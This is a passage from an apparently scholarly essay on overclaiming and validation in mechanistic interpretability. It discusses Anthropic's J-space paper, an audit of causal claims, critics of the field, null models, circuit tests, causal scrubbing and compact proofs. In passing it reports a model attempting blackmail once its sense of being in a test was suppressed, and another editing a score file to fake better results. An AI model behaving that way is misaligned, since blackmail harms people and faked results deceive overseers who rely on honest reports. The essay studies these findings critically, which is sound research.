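The second case is more recent, and it reached a far larger audience. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that a small part of Claude's activations plays a role similar to conscious access in people. The comparison comes from global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel that many brain systems can read. The researchers, at Anthropic, named this part of the activations the J-space, after the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. For each layer ℓ they calculated

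J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ shifts the last layer. Averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves the effect that an activation typically has, whatever the context. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then by the matrix that turns the last layer into logits, ranks every token by how strongly the activation disposes the model to output it, now or later. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

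On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

A control makes this much better evidence than a single example. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the new answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder produced the new answer in 28% of trials, and that fell to 6% when the researchers also held the middle step's J-space values fixed. So on prompts of this type, most of the middle step's effect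 on the answer goes through the J-space.

The evidence is more mixed for another claim, that many different processes can use the same J-space direction. The researchers tried 192 swaps across four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each. The expected answer came first in 76 swaps (40%), and doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and they failed most often where the lens had shown little of the original concept before the swap. To explain the poor results for number words, the researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may use the wrong direction for them.

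Even 40% is impressive, since a random disturbance would hardly ever produce "Beijing". The swaps show that such shared representations exist. But *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's post about the paper, includes only the swap from France to China, which worked for the capital, language, continent and currency, and leaves out the 76 out of 192. The table compares other passages on the same experiments.

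| Subject | In the paper | In the post |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the middle step of a question | Works in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 | The second step "went along with whatever we put in it" |
| Reading the lens | Some lists of words make no sense, and nobody has counted how many | A list of words "which we can simply read" |
| Ablation | Removes the ten strongest directions, of about 25 active, in some layers, and spares likely output words | "Deleting the J-space entirely" |
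| Words such as "damn" when the model fails to suppress a concept | A tentative sign of self-monitoring, which could be a reaction to the instruction itself | Claude "seems to notice when its control fails" |

None of these passages is fabricated. In the sentence about deleting the J-space, Anthropic explains that the researchers removed its most active contents. Near the end of the post, Anthropic calls the lens imperfect and says it can find only concepts with single-token names. But readers who want to know how often the swaps work have to find the figures in a very long paper.

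The row about "damn" is a mild case of "consistent with" turning into "shows". When told not to think about something while copying a sentence, the trained model had "damn" among its top lens words on 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. Neither model had it on any trial when told to think about the thing. We would expect this result if the model registered its own failure, but also if the word "don't" were enough to trigger the reaction. Anthropic's post kept a hedge ("seems") but left out the second explanation.

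Some of the strongest wording is in the paper itself. Its title refers to language models in general, but the experiments used a few versions of Claude, and the researchers write that they don't know whether smaller models have a workspace as rich, or one at all. The post is more careful than the paper about one result. When the researchers suppressed directions such as "fake" and "fictional" during a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail, which it otherwise never did. The researchers write in the paper's introduction that ablations like this can surface "malicious propensities that were otherwise concealed". In the post, Anthropic concludes only that the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test.

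### From "conscious access" to consciousness

The coverage went furthest beyond the paper in its use of the word "conscious". Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for report, reasoning and control, from phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences. Gurnee and colleagues claim functional similarities to access consciousness and take no position on how it relates to phenomenal consciousness. They also list features that the theory attributes to the brain and their model lacks, including clearly separate specialised processors and signals that loop back through the same circuits.

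Outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment expressed similar reservations. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's best-known version call the result a landmark, but say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, has not yet been fully demonstrated. They also find the J-space's capacity of about 25 concepts high compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind, though they suspect that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea.

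A Chinese news site reported the result the next day under a headline that means "Anthropic has just discovered that Claude has 'grown' consciousness" (智东西's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026)). The article stays closer to the paper than its headline does. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had reproduced all the core conclusions on an open model, while Anthropic mentions a replication of "some of our findings". Both descriptions could be true if the core conclusions are only some of the findings, but they give quite different impressions of how much was replicated.

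Other journalists were careful. Axios reported in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, even though the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. In August, Bergmann (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that both admirers and critics had often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious, but that the actual claim was an analogy with one theory of conscious thought.

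Much of the strong language in the news coverage began with Anthropic. In the post, the company wrote that it could read "some of these hidden thoughts directly" and that the findings had changed its understanding of "how Claude's mind works". The headline of Martindale (2026), *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, repeats the first claim without the word "some". The "mind" in Tahir (2026), *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, also comes from Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* takes its title from Anthropic's video, but the rest of the headline adds the claim that the AI "has created its own brain space". The J-space consists of combinations of directions, which run through the same activations as everything else and account for less than a tenth of their variance, so it isn't a separate compartment.

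Medicine has better statistics on this pattern. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the underlying papers and the resulting news. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, and nobody has done the same for interpretability. Still, the result suggests that a company's post is a good place to prevent overclaiming.

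### An audit of causal claims

Researchers also overclaim to one another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how interpretability papers justify causal claims. They were looking for identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a particular causal claim and not some rival. In the factual-recall case, one such assumption was that the layer where restoration works best is the layer whose weights hold the fact. A good score usually doesn't test the assumption behind it, as their comparison of four methods brings out. (Probing, in the bottom row, means checking whether a concept can be read off a model's activations.)

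| Method | What researchers report | What the causal claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The change in logit difference | The patch acts through the model's normal route, not a dormant or parallel one |
| Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature | The change in behaviour | The dictionary's features are the units the model itself uses |
| Causal abstraction | How well an algorithm's variables match the activations | The search found a real match and not an accidental one |
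| Probing with ablation | The effect of removing a component | The concept sits in that component, and removal takes all of it out |

Lin and Liu first coded ten well-known papers, citing evidence from the main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state any. Lin and Liu found no test in any of the papers that could falsify its claim. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. The remaining two kept validation separate from causal argument, and both were about how the methods fail.

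Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of a causal argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled coding disagreements.

The second audit is much weaker evidence than it looks. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract can't contain a numbered section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed, whatever the full papers contain. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and only moderately on substitution (0.43). When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the settled codes on disclosure fell to 0.08. Lin and Liu treat the low agreement as a finding, because coders would easily spot clearly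 stated assumptions. That may be part of the explanation, but vague coding rules would also lower agreement.

The first audit had only one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so they don't offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. At least one code is also debatable. Lin and Liu record that Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect object identification (IOI) has no test that could falsify its claims, and they list completeness among the assumptions it should have stated and tested. But Wang and colleagues did test completeness, and they reported that their circuit failed the test. (Lin and Liu also say the circuit has ten heads, when it has 26.) A paper can evidently examine an assumption without giving it a separate section, and auditors who look mainly for that section will miss this.

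#### The proposed rule

Lin and Liu want conferences to adopt a rule from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect have to say what makes the claim valid. Under their rule, authors would:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
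4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

For example, the rule would have required the 2022 paper on factual recall to state that tracing effects reveal where weights store a fact, and to name a finding that would count against this. An obvious candidate is that edits succeed just as well where tracing finds little, which Hase and colleagues reported a year later. Readers would have known that an experiment testing this was missing, though the rule wouldn't have produced it.

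Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that such researchers can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. This reply also leaves a loophole, because someone who reads that certain heads "are associated with" an answer will probably still picture them producing it. Lin and Liu also worry that the sections could turn into boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for it. Still, putting the first two items in the abstract is sensible, because many readers stop there. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the limits of their work at length near the end of their paper, but this did little to restrain the headlines.

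### The dispute over the field's record

Some critics object to the research methods as well as the wording. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability relied too heavily on hand-picked examples and toy tasks. A network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, and some will look meaningful by chance. If 5% of meaningless subnetworks look meaningful, a researcher who inspects 200 meaningless ones will find about ten that do, and a paper that presents three of them will look convincing. Casper wanted researchers to correct for the number of hypotheses they test, as statisticians do.

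He also objected that researchers choose tasks for which a person can guess the mechanism in advance, whereas people train neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. His example was the IOI circuit. In one of his prompts, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to name the person Bob gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so a model that discarded repeated names would answer "Alice". Casper found that GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The published mechanism may well be right for its templates, but the model must do something else here, so "how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects" is too broad a description of what Wang and colleagues explained.

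The complaint about toy tasks has weakened somewhat since then. Lindsey and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues studied models that Anthropic was selling to the public, and part of the J-space work concerns blackmail and faked data. The complaint about selected examples still applies, but less to results with a stated success rate, such as the 76 of 192 swaps that succeeded.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object on different grounds in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They consider AI models complex systems, like the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short description could capture the model's behaviour, the model would not have needed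 to be so large. The details it leaves out will mostly be edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2020, researchers found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a decision, barely changed when parts of the network were randomised. In 2025, Google DeepMind moved effort away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, including one in which they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

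Their argument from size is good against short explanations of a whole model, but weaker against short explanations of one behaviour on one kind of input, because the terabytes also hold everything else the model can do. Their point about edge cases applies even to these narrower explanations, since the IOI circuit misses most of GPT-2 small's errors.

Later in 2025, Chris Potts of Stanford answered sceptics in general, without naming Casper or Hendrycks, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists aren't discouraged by their harder task. This doesn't fully answer the argument from size, because being able to measure every part of a system makes experiments easier but doesn't guarantee a short explanation.

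Potts is more persuasive on usefulness. He cites a 2013 method for visualising image networks that led to a record-setting classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. But he counts all kinds of informal analysis as interpretability, so his examples are weaker evidence about mechanistic work in particular.

Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or repair it. He wrote that he had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

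The J-space work comes closer to such a story, but it is easy to overstate. In one of Anthropic's examples, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This is useful evidence about what the model represented at the time, but the edit was visible in what the model wrote, so an auditor could have caught it without the lens.

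### Whether idealisation excuses the omissions

Explanations that leave things out, or are even strictly false, have a respectable defence. Physicists use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls assumptions like these felicitous falsehoods. In her view, they help people understand because the difference from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand, and they bring out something a fully accurate description would obscure.

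By this standard, much of the loss that earlier sections described is legitimate. The one-sentence account of IOI is false in many details, but it still led to a correct prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also idealise when they treat the J-space as a loose collection of separate concepts, and they write that the real structure is probably richer.

The defence depends on knowing where the idealisation stops working. Chemists know that the gas law fails badly near the point where a gas turns to liquid, and they have other equations for that range. An undisclosed idealisation isn't worthless, because a student who learned the law without this warning would still understand a good deal about gases. But the student wouldn't know when the law was safe to use. Someone who knew only the short account of IOI would be in the same position with Casper's sentence about roller skates, and would confidently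 predict "Alice".

Other omissions are not idealisations. A writer who presents four successful swaps and leaves out that 116 of 192 failed gives the reader a wrong idea of how often the mechanism holds, without making the account of it any simpler. Changing "consistent with" to "shows" likewise makes the reader more certain of the explanation without changing its content. Elgin's argument justifies a simplified picture of the model if the writer says, or the audience already knows, what the simplification is good for, so it does not justify either of these practices.

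### Changes to how researchers publish

Much of the information that would correct an overclaim already exists, but few readers see it. Lan and colleagues list failed replications, small counterexamples, negative results and partial extensions, which researchers tend to leave in forum threads, chat servers and private messages because none is enough for a paper. They propose "continuous reviewing", in which anyone can use a shared platform to attach such results to a published claim at any time. This would supplement peer review, which normally ends when a paper is published and did not prevent the dispute over group multiplication.

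They make two further proposals. The first is that, as comments accumulate, the community would turn recurring good advice into guidelines, such as testing on random samples and reporting the cases that fail. Biologists did something similar in 2001, when they agreed on the minimum information to publish with experiments on gene activity. The second proposal is a record of which claims depend on which evidence. Other researchers had been using causal tracing to decide which layers to edit, and such a record would have flagged their papers as soon as Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to this. At present, a reader has to know both literatures to notice the problem.

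This is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. It needs people to check other people's results, and academic careers offer little reward for that. Lan and colleagues also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to inform judgement, not to certify papers.

Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with the J-space researchers before the paper was published. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that nobody had shown ignition and suggested presenting stimuli at graded strengths. The final paper includes a related experiment, in which the researchers blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other. Anthropic published the commentary,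 including its reservations, alongside the paper and released code so that others could repeat the work on open models.

But Anthropic chose those reviewers, and an invited commentary is easier to arrange for a famous result than for an ordinary one. People who read only the post also see none of this. The post leaves out how often the swaps work, which would have taken one more sentence to include.

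## Tests that could show an explanation to be wrong

Casper used a single sentence about roller skates to show that the short account of indirect object identification (IOI) is too broad. Finding such a counterexample depends on someone thinking of the right input, so researchers have also developed systematic tests that an explanation can fail. Each test can catch some errors but misses others.

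| Test | What researchers do | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Run the same analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism | The method would have produced the finding anyway |
| Statistical circuit tests | Compare a circuit with the full model and with random circuits | The circuit is incomplete, has useless parts or is no better than a random one |
| Causal scrubbing | Swap all activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable | The model uses information that the explanation calls irrelevant |
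| Compact proof | Use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy | The explanation leaves out too much to guarantee the behaviour |
| Known answer | Try the method on a system whose mechanism they already know | The method is unreliable |
| Advance commitment | Fix predictions and thresholds before seeing the results | Someone adjusted the claim or the test to fit the data |

### Null models

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

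The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used BERT with random weights as their null model. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and found parts of its activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also detected sentiment better than chance, although the network itself was untrained.

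A correction for multiple tests removes such weak correlations. A probe's success on a model with random weights can be harder to dismiss. Random weights scramble a sentence's words but don't erase the differences between them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful".

#### Why 20 random networks can be enough

A fairer comparison is therefore with random networks instead of random guessing. Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on B random versions of the network and calculate

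p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network and the 20 random versions would each be equally likely to score highest. The trained network would then beat all 20 by luck one time in 21, so the p-value for that result is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one random version matches its score, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

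Twenty random versions are enough for only one comparison. Someone who tests all 12 layers of BERT and uses the simplest correction, dividing 5% by 12, needs a p-value of at most about 0.004. That takes at least 239 random versions.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random versions for each. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. A probe explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better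 than the random ones, so the model adds some geographical structure, but most of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

#### Random networks and random autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of features, and the researchers scored each label by how well it picked out the tokens that activate the feature. In the larger models, the scores were about as high for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the measure does not give high scores to everything.

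A feature that an autoencoder finds in a random network probably responds to the text. Any particular word is rare, and even a random network treats the same word somewhat similarly each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it and a labeller can describe that feature correctly. The label "fires on 'river'" would be true even though the model had not learned the feature. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in the range of tokens their features respond to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

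Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the features' directions at random values. Another fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires at random values, so it could learn only the thresholds and the directions. In the main comparison, these baselines scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing one fact without disturbing others.

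A third version could adjust its random directions, provided that each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This limit allows more learning than it seems to, because a direction can satisfy it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the original. Good scores for this version are therefore weaker evidence than good scores for the other two that the features are arbitrary.

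A null model can show only that a method would have reported the same finding regardless of what the model had learned. If a probe is more accurate on the trained model than on every random network, training put the information there, but the model may never use it. An explanation can also assign the wrong role to a feature that the model did learn, and a comparison with random networks would not reveal the mistake.

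### Deciding what an explanation has to answer

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Three choices then determine whether it is a good one:

- the query distribution μ, which says what questions the explanation must answer and how often each comes up
- the class of explanations E, such as all possible circuits
- the error measure D, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's

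The quality of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Most familiar scores are special cases. For a circuit's faithfulness score, for example, the query is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and D might be a KL divergence.

Testing an explanation with too few queries cannot rule out false explanations. Suppose that parts A and B of a network each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and that the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for every input. But if researchers add a query that sets B to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit wrongly predicts 0. It is easy to see which intervention reveals the error in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance.

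The framework also separates four failures that people often lump together as fragility.

| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of prompts gives another circuit | Resample, and correct for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best circuit made of whole heads fits poorly | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
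| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Add interventions or narrow the class, and report every explanation that remains |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe finds sentiment, and the paper says the model computes it | Use null models, or claim less |

Researchers should therefore report the behaviour, inputs and three choices above, along with the error of the best explanation they found. They should also say whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, how much the result varies with the data and settings, which null models they tried and how far the claim extends. They could still choose questions that favour their explanation, but readers would know which questions they chose. This recommendation does not apply to exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses for later testing.

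### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi and colleagues turned three ideals for a circuit into hypothesis tests.

A circuit passes the **equivalence** test if it and the full model outscore each other about equally often, meaning the circuit scores higher on 40% to 60% of prompts.

**Independence** requires that the model's scores with the circuit removed be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. Any relationship means that some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.

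**Minimality** requires every edge in the circuit to matter. To measure the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of that path's edges. Removing an edge of the original circuit should usually change the score more than removing the random path's edge does.

The tests covered six circuits. In the year task below, the model must give a later end year for a war that began in 1711. In the induction task, it must continue a repeated sequence.

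| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are known to be correct, so a test that rejected one would be too strict. The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the others come from smaller transformers. Even so, each of the two was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. The researchers could also remove about half of the edges from the circuit for the year task without making it less faithful.

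Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes when the data show no clear discrepancy. A small sample makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real discrepancy. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 10 too high on half the prompts and 10 too low on the rest would pass.

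Judging a circuit by the damage its removal does can be misleading. When the researchers removed components by replacing their activations with those from another prompt, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they used zero ablation, which sets activations to zero.

None of these three tests checks what the components do, so an explanation could list the right edges, describe every head's role incorrectly and still pass.

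### Causal scrubbing

A test of the roles an explanation assigns to a model's parts has to use its account of what each part represents. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described such a test in *Causal Scrubbing*. The method aims to make every swap of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is true.

Take a network that reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and the network answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The third number is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), a simplified version of the test goes like this:

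1. Replace A's activation with its value on another input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Replace B's activation with its value on a different input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. Replace everything the explanation calls irrelevant with values from a random input.
4. Let the network finish, and measure its loss.

If A actually checks for numbers greater than 6, the first swap will sometimes change the answer. The full algorithm works backwards from the output, makes all the permitted swaps at once and averages the loss over many inputs. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

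The researchers first tried this on a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. They believed three attention heads supplied the answer. Two of them checked that the sequence began with an opening bracket and had as many opening as closing brackets, and the third checked that no bracket closed before it opened. The researchers scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. A detailed account of the first two heads scored 88%, a detailed account of the third scored 84%, and both together scored 72%. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

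The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model. A simple version of the usual account, in which a head matches just the current token, recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the head match three tokens in a row and use several other sources of information. The simple account is partly right, but it leaves out most of what makes these heads useful to the model on ordinary text.

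#### False explanations that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a group of researchers tested the method on small programs with known mechanisms. One program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. A false explanation holds that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

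| Last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 before and after, so the false explanation scores 100%. The swaps reduce the error on some inputs and increase it equally on others. This can happen only if the model already makes mistakes, and checking the individual errors would reveal it.

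Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between procedures that give the same result if the explanation doesn't specify the steps. The explanation "this part sorts the list" will pass whichever sorting method the network uses. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that this is not a general limit. An explanation that specified the steps of one sorting method would fail if the model used another.

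Redwood Research listed further limitations. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. As with faithfulness, an explanation can also score too high if it leaves out parts that work against the answer, such as the Negative Name Movers in IOI.

Few people have used the method. One of its creators, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability. He suspected that others avoided it partly because "it makes your explanations look bad", and he described the team's own results on IOI as mediocre. Another commenter replied that it had worked well on toy models and that an explanation of modular arithmetic had held up. Researchers also have no agreed way to interpret a middling score. A score of 72% means that the explanation is missing something, which could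 be one important step or many trivial ones.

### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing gives an average over sampled inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues instead used explanations to prove that a model's accuracy cannot fall below a certain level.

The models were one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. The simplest way to prove such a model's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This is feasible with four numbers from 0 to 63, which give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. It requires no understanding of how the model works, and it would be infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

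An explanation can shorten the proof by letting it cover many inputs at once. For example, if the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output, researchers can group inputs by their largest number and calculate the worst case in each group. If the model would still give the right answer in that case, it gives the right answer for every input in the group.

Checking groups of inputs instead of every input gives a looser guarantee. If a model's true accuracy is 99%, checking every input proves 99%, while a proof that checks a few thousand groups might guarantee 90% with a good explanation and 5% with a poor one. A proof's length and tightness have to be judged together, because anyone can get a tight bound by checking enough cases. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing these proofs and found that shorter ones seemed to require more understanding of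 the mechanism. Among these, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use the method to grade any causal explanation, however they arrived at it. Because the proof has to hold for the actual weights, a wrong explanation can make the guarantee too weak to be useful, but it cannot make it false. Wilson Wu and colleagues tested their account of group multiplication this way.

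The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the model that the explanation treats as noise. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 and the explanation ignores ten small terms, each of which can shift the lead by 1 in either direction. If their signs are random, the terms will mostly cancel, typically shifting the lead by about 3, so the model will usually be right. But a proof has to allow for all ten terms reducing the lead, which would leave the right answer behind by 5. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and found that they compound through the calculation. The researchers suggest that it may be necessary to accept arguments about typical cases instead of worst cases.

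A weak bound therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong or merely incomplete in ways that rarely matter. A strong bound applies only to the behaviour and inputs named in the proof. The 2024 models had no MLPs, and nobody has shown that the approach can work for a large language model.

### Systems with known mechanisms

All these tests evaluate one explanation. Researchers can also test the method that produced it by applying that method to something people already understand.

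In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on a system that was already understood. They analysed a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early video-game consoles and home computers, as if it were a brain. They removed its transistors one at a time while it ran three games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. Some removals stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, which that game happened to depend on, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other standard methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Ablation results in language models can be misread in the same way, because an attention head can be necessary for one task without being specific to it.

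Researchers can also build transformers for which the correct explanation is known. A tool called Tracr compiles a program into a transformer's weights, and Shi and colleagues used it to obtain two of their circuits. But compiled weights look little like trained ones. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of more realistic, semi-synthetic transformers. They trained each network with interchange interventions so that chosen parts represented chosen variables and the remaining parts did not affect the output.

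This only reduces the problem. If researchers train a network naturally, they cannot be sure what mechanism it learned. If they force a mechanism on it, a method that works on that network may fail on ordinary ones.

#### Known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. They combined 3,200 invented features into activations with 100 dimensions, about 20 features at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

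When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. A small difference in design therefore determined whether the method worked, and the variance explained by BatchTopK (about 67%) did not indicate that it had failed. Because the artificial features were random, independent directions, and those in a language model probably are not, we cannot use this experiment to estimate what share of real features an autoencoder finds.

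#### A shared benchmark

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which ranks methods on the same tasks and models. The best methods for finding circuits were those based on attribution patching (a fast estimate of activation patching) and those that learn which edges to keep. Distributed alignment search, the supervised method involved in the dispute over dormant pathways, was best at locating a particular variable in a model's activations. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons at this task.

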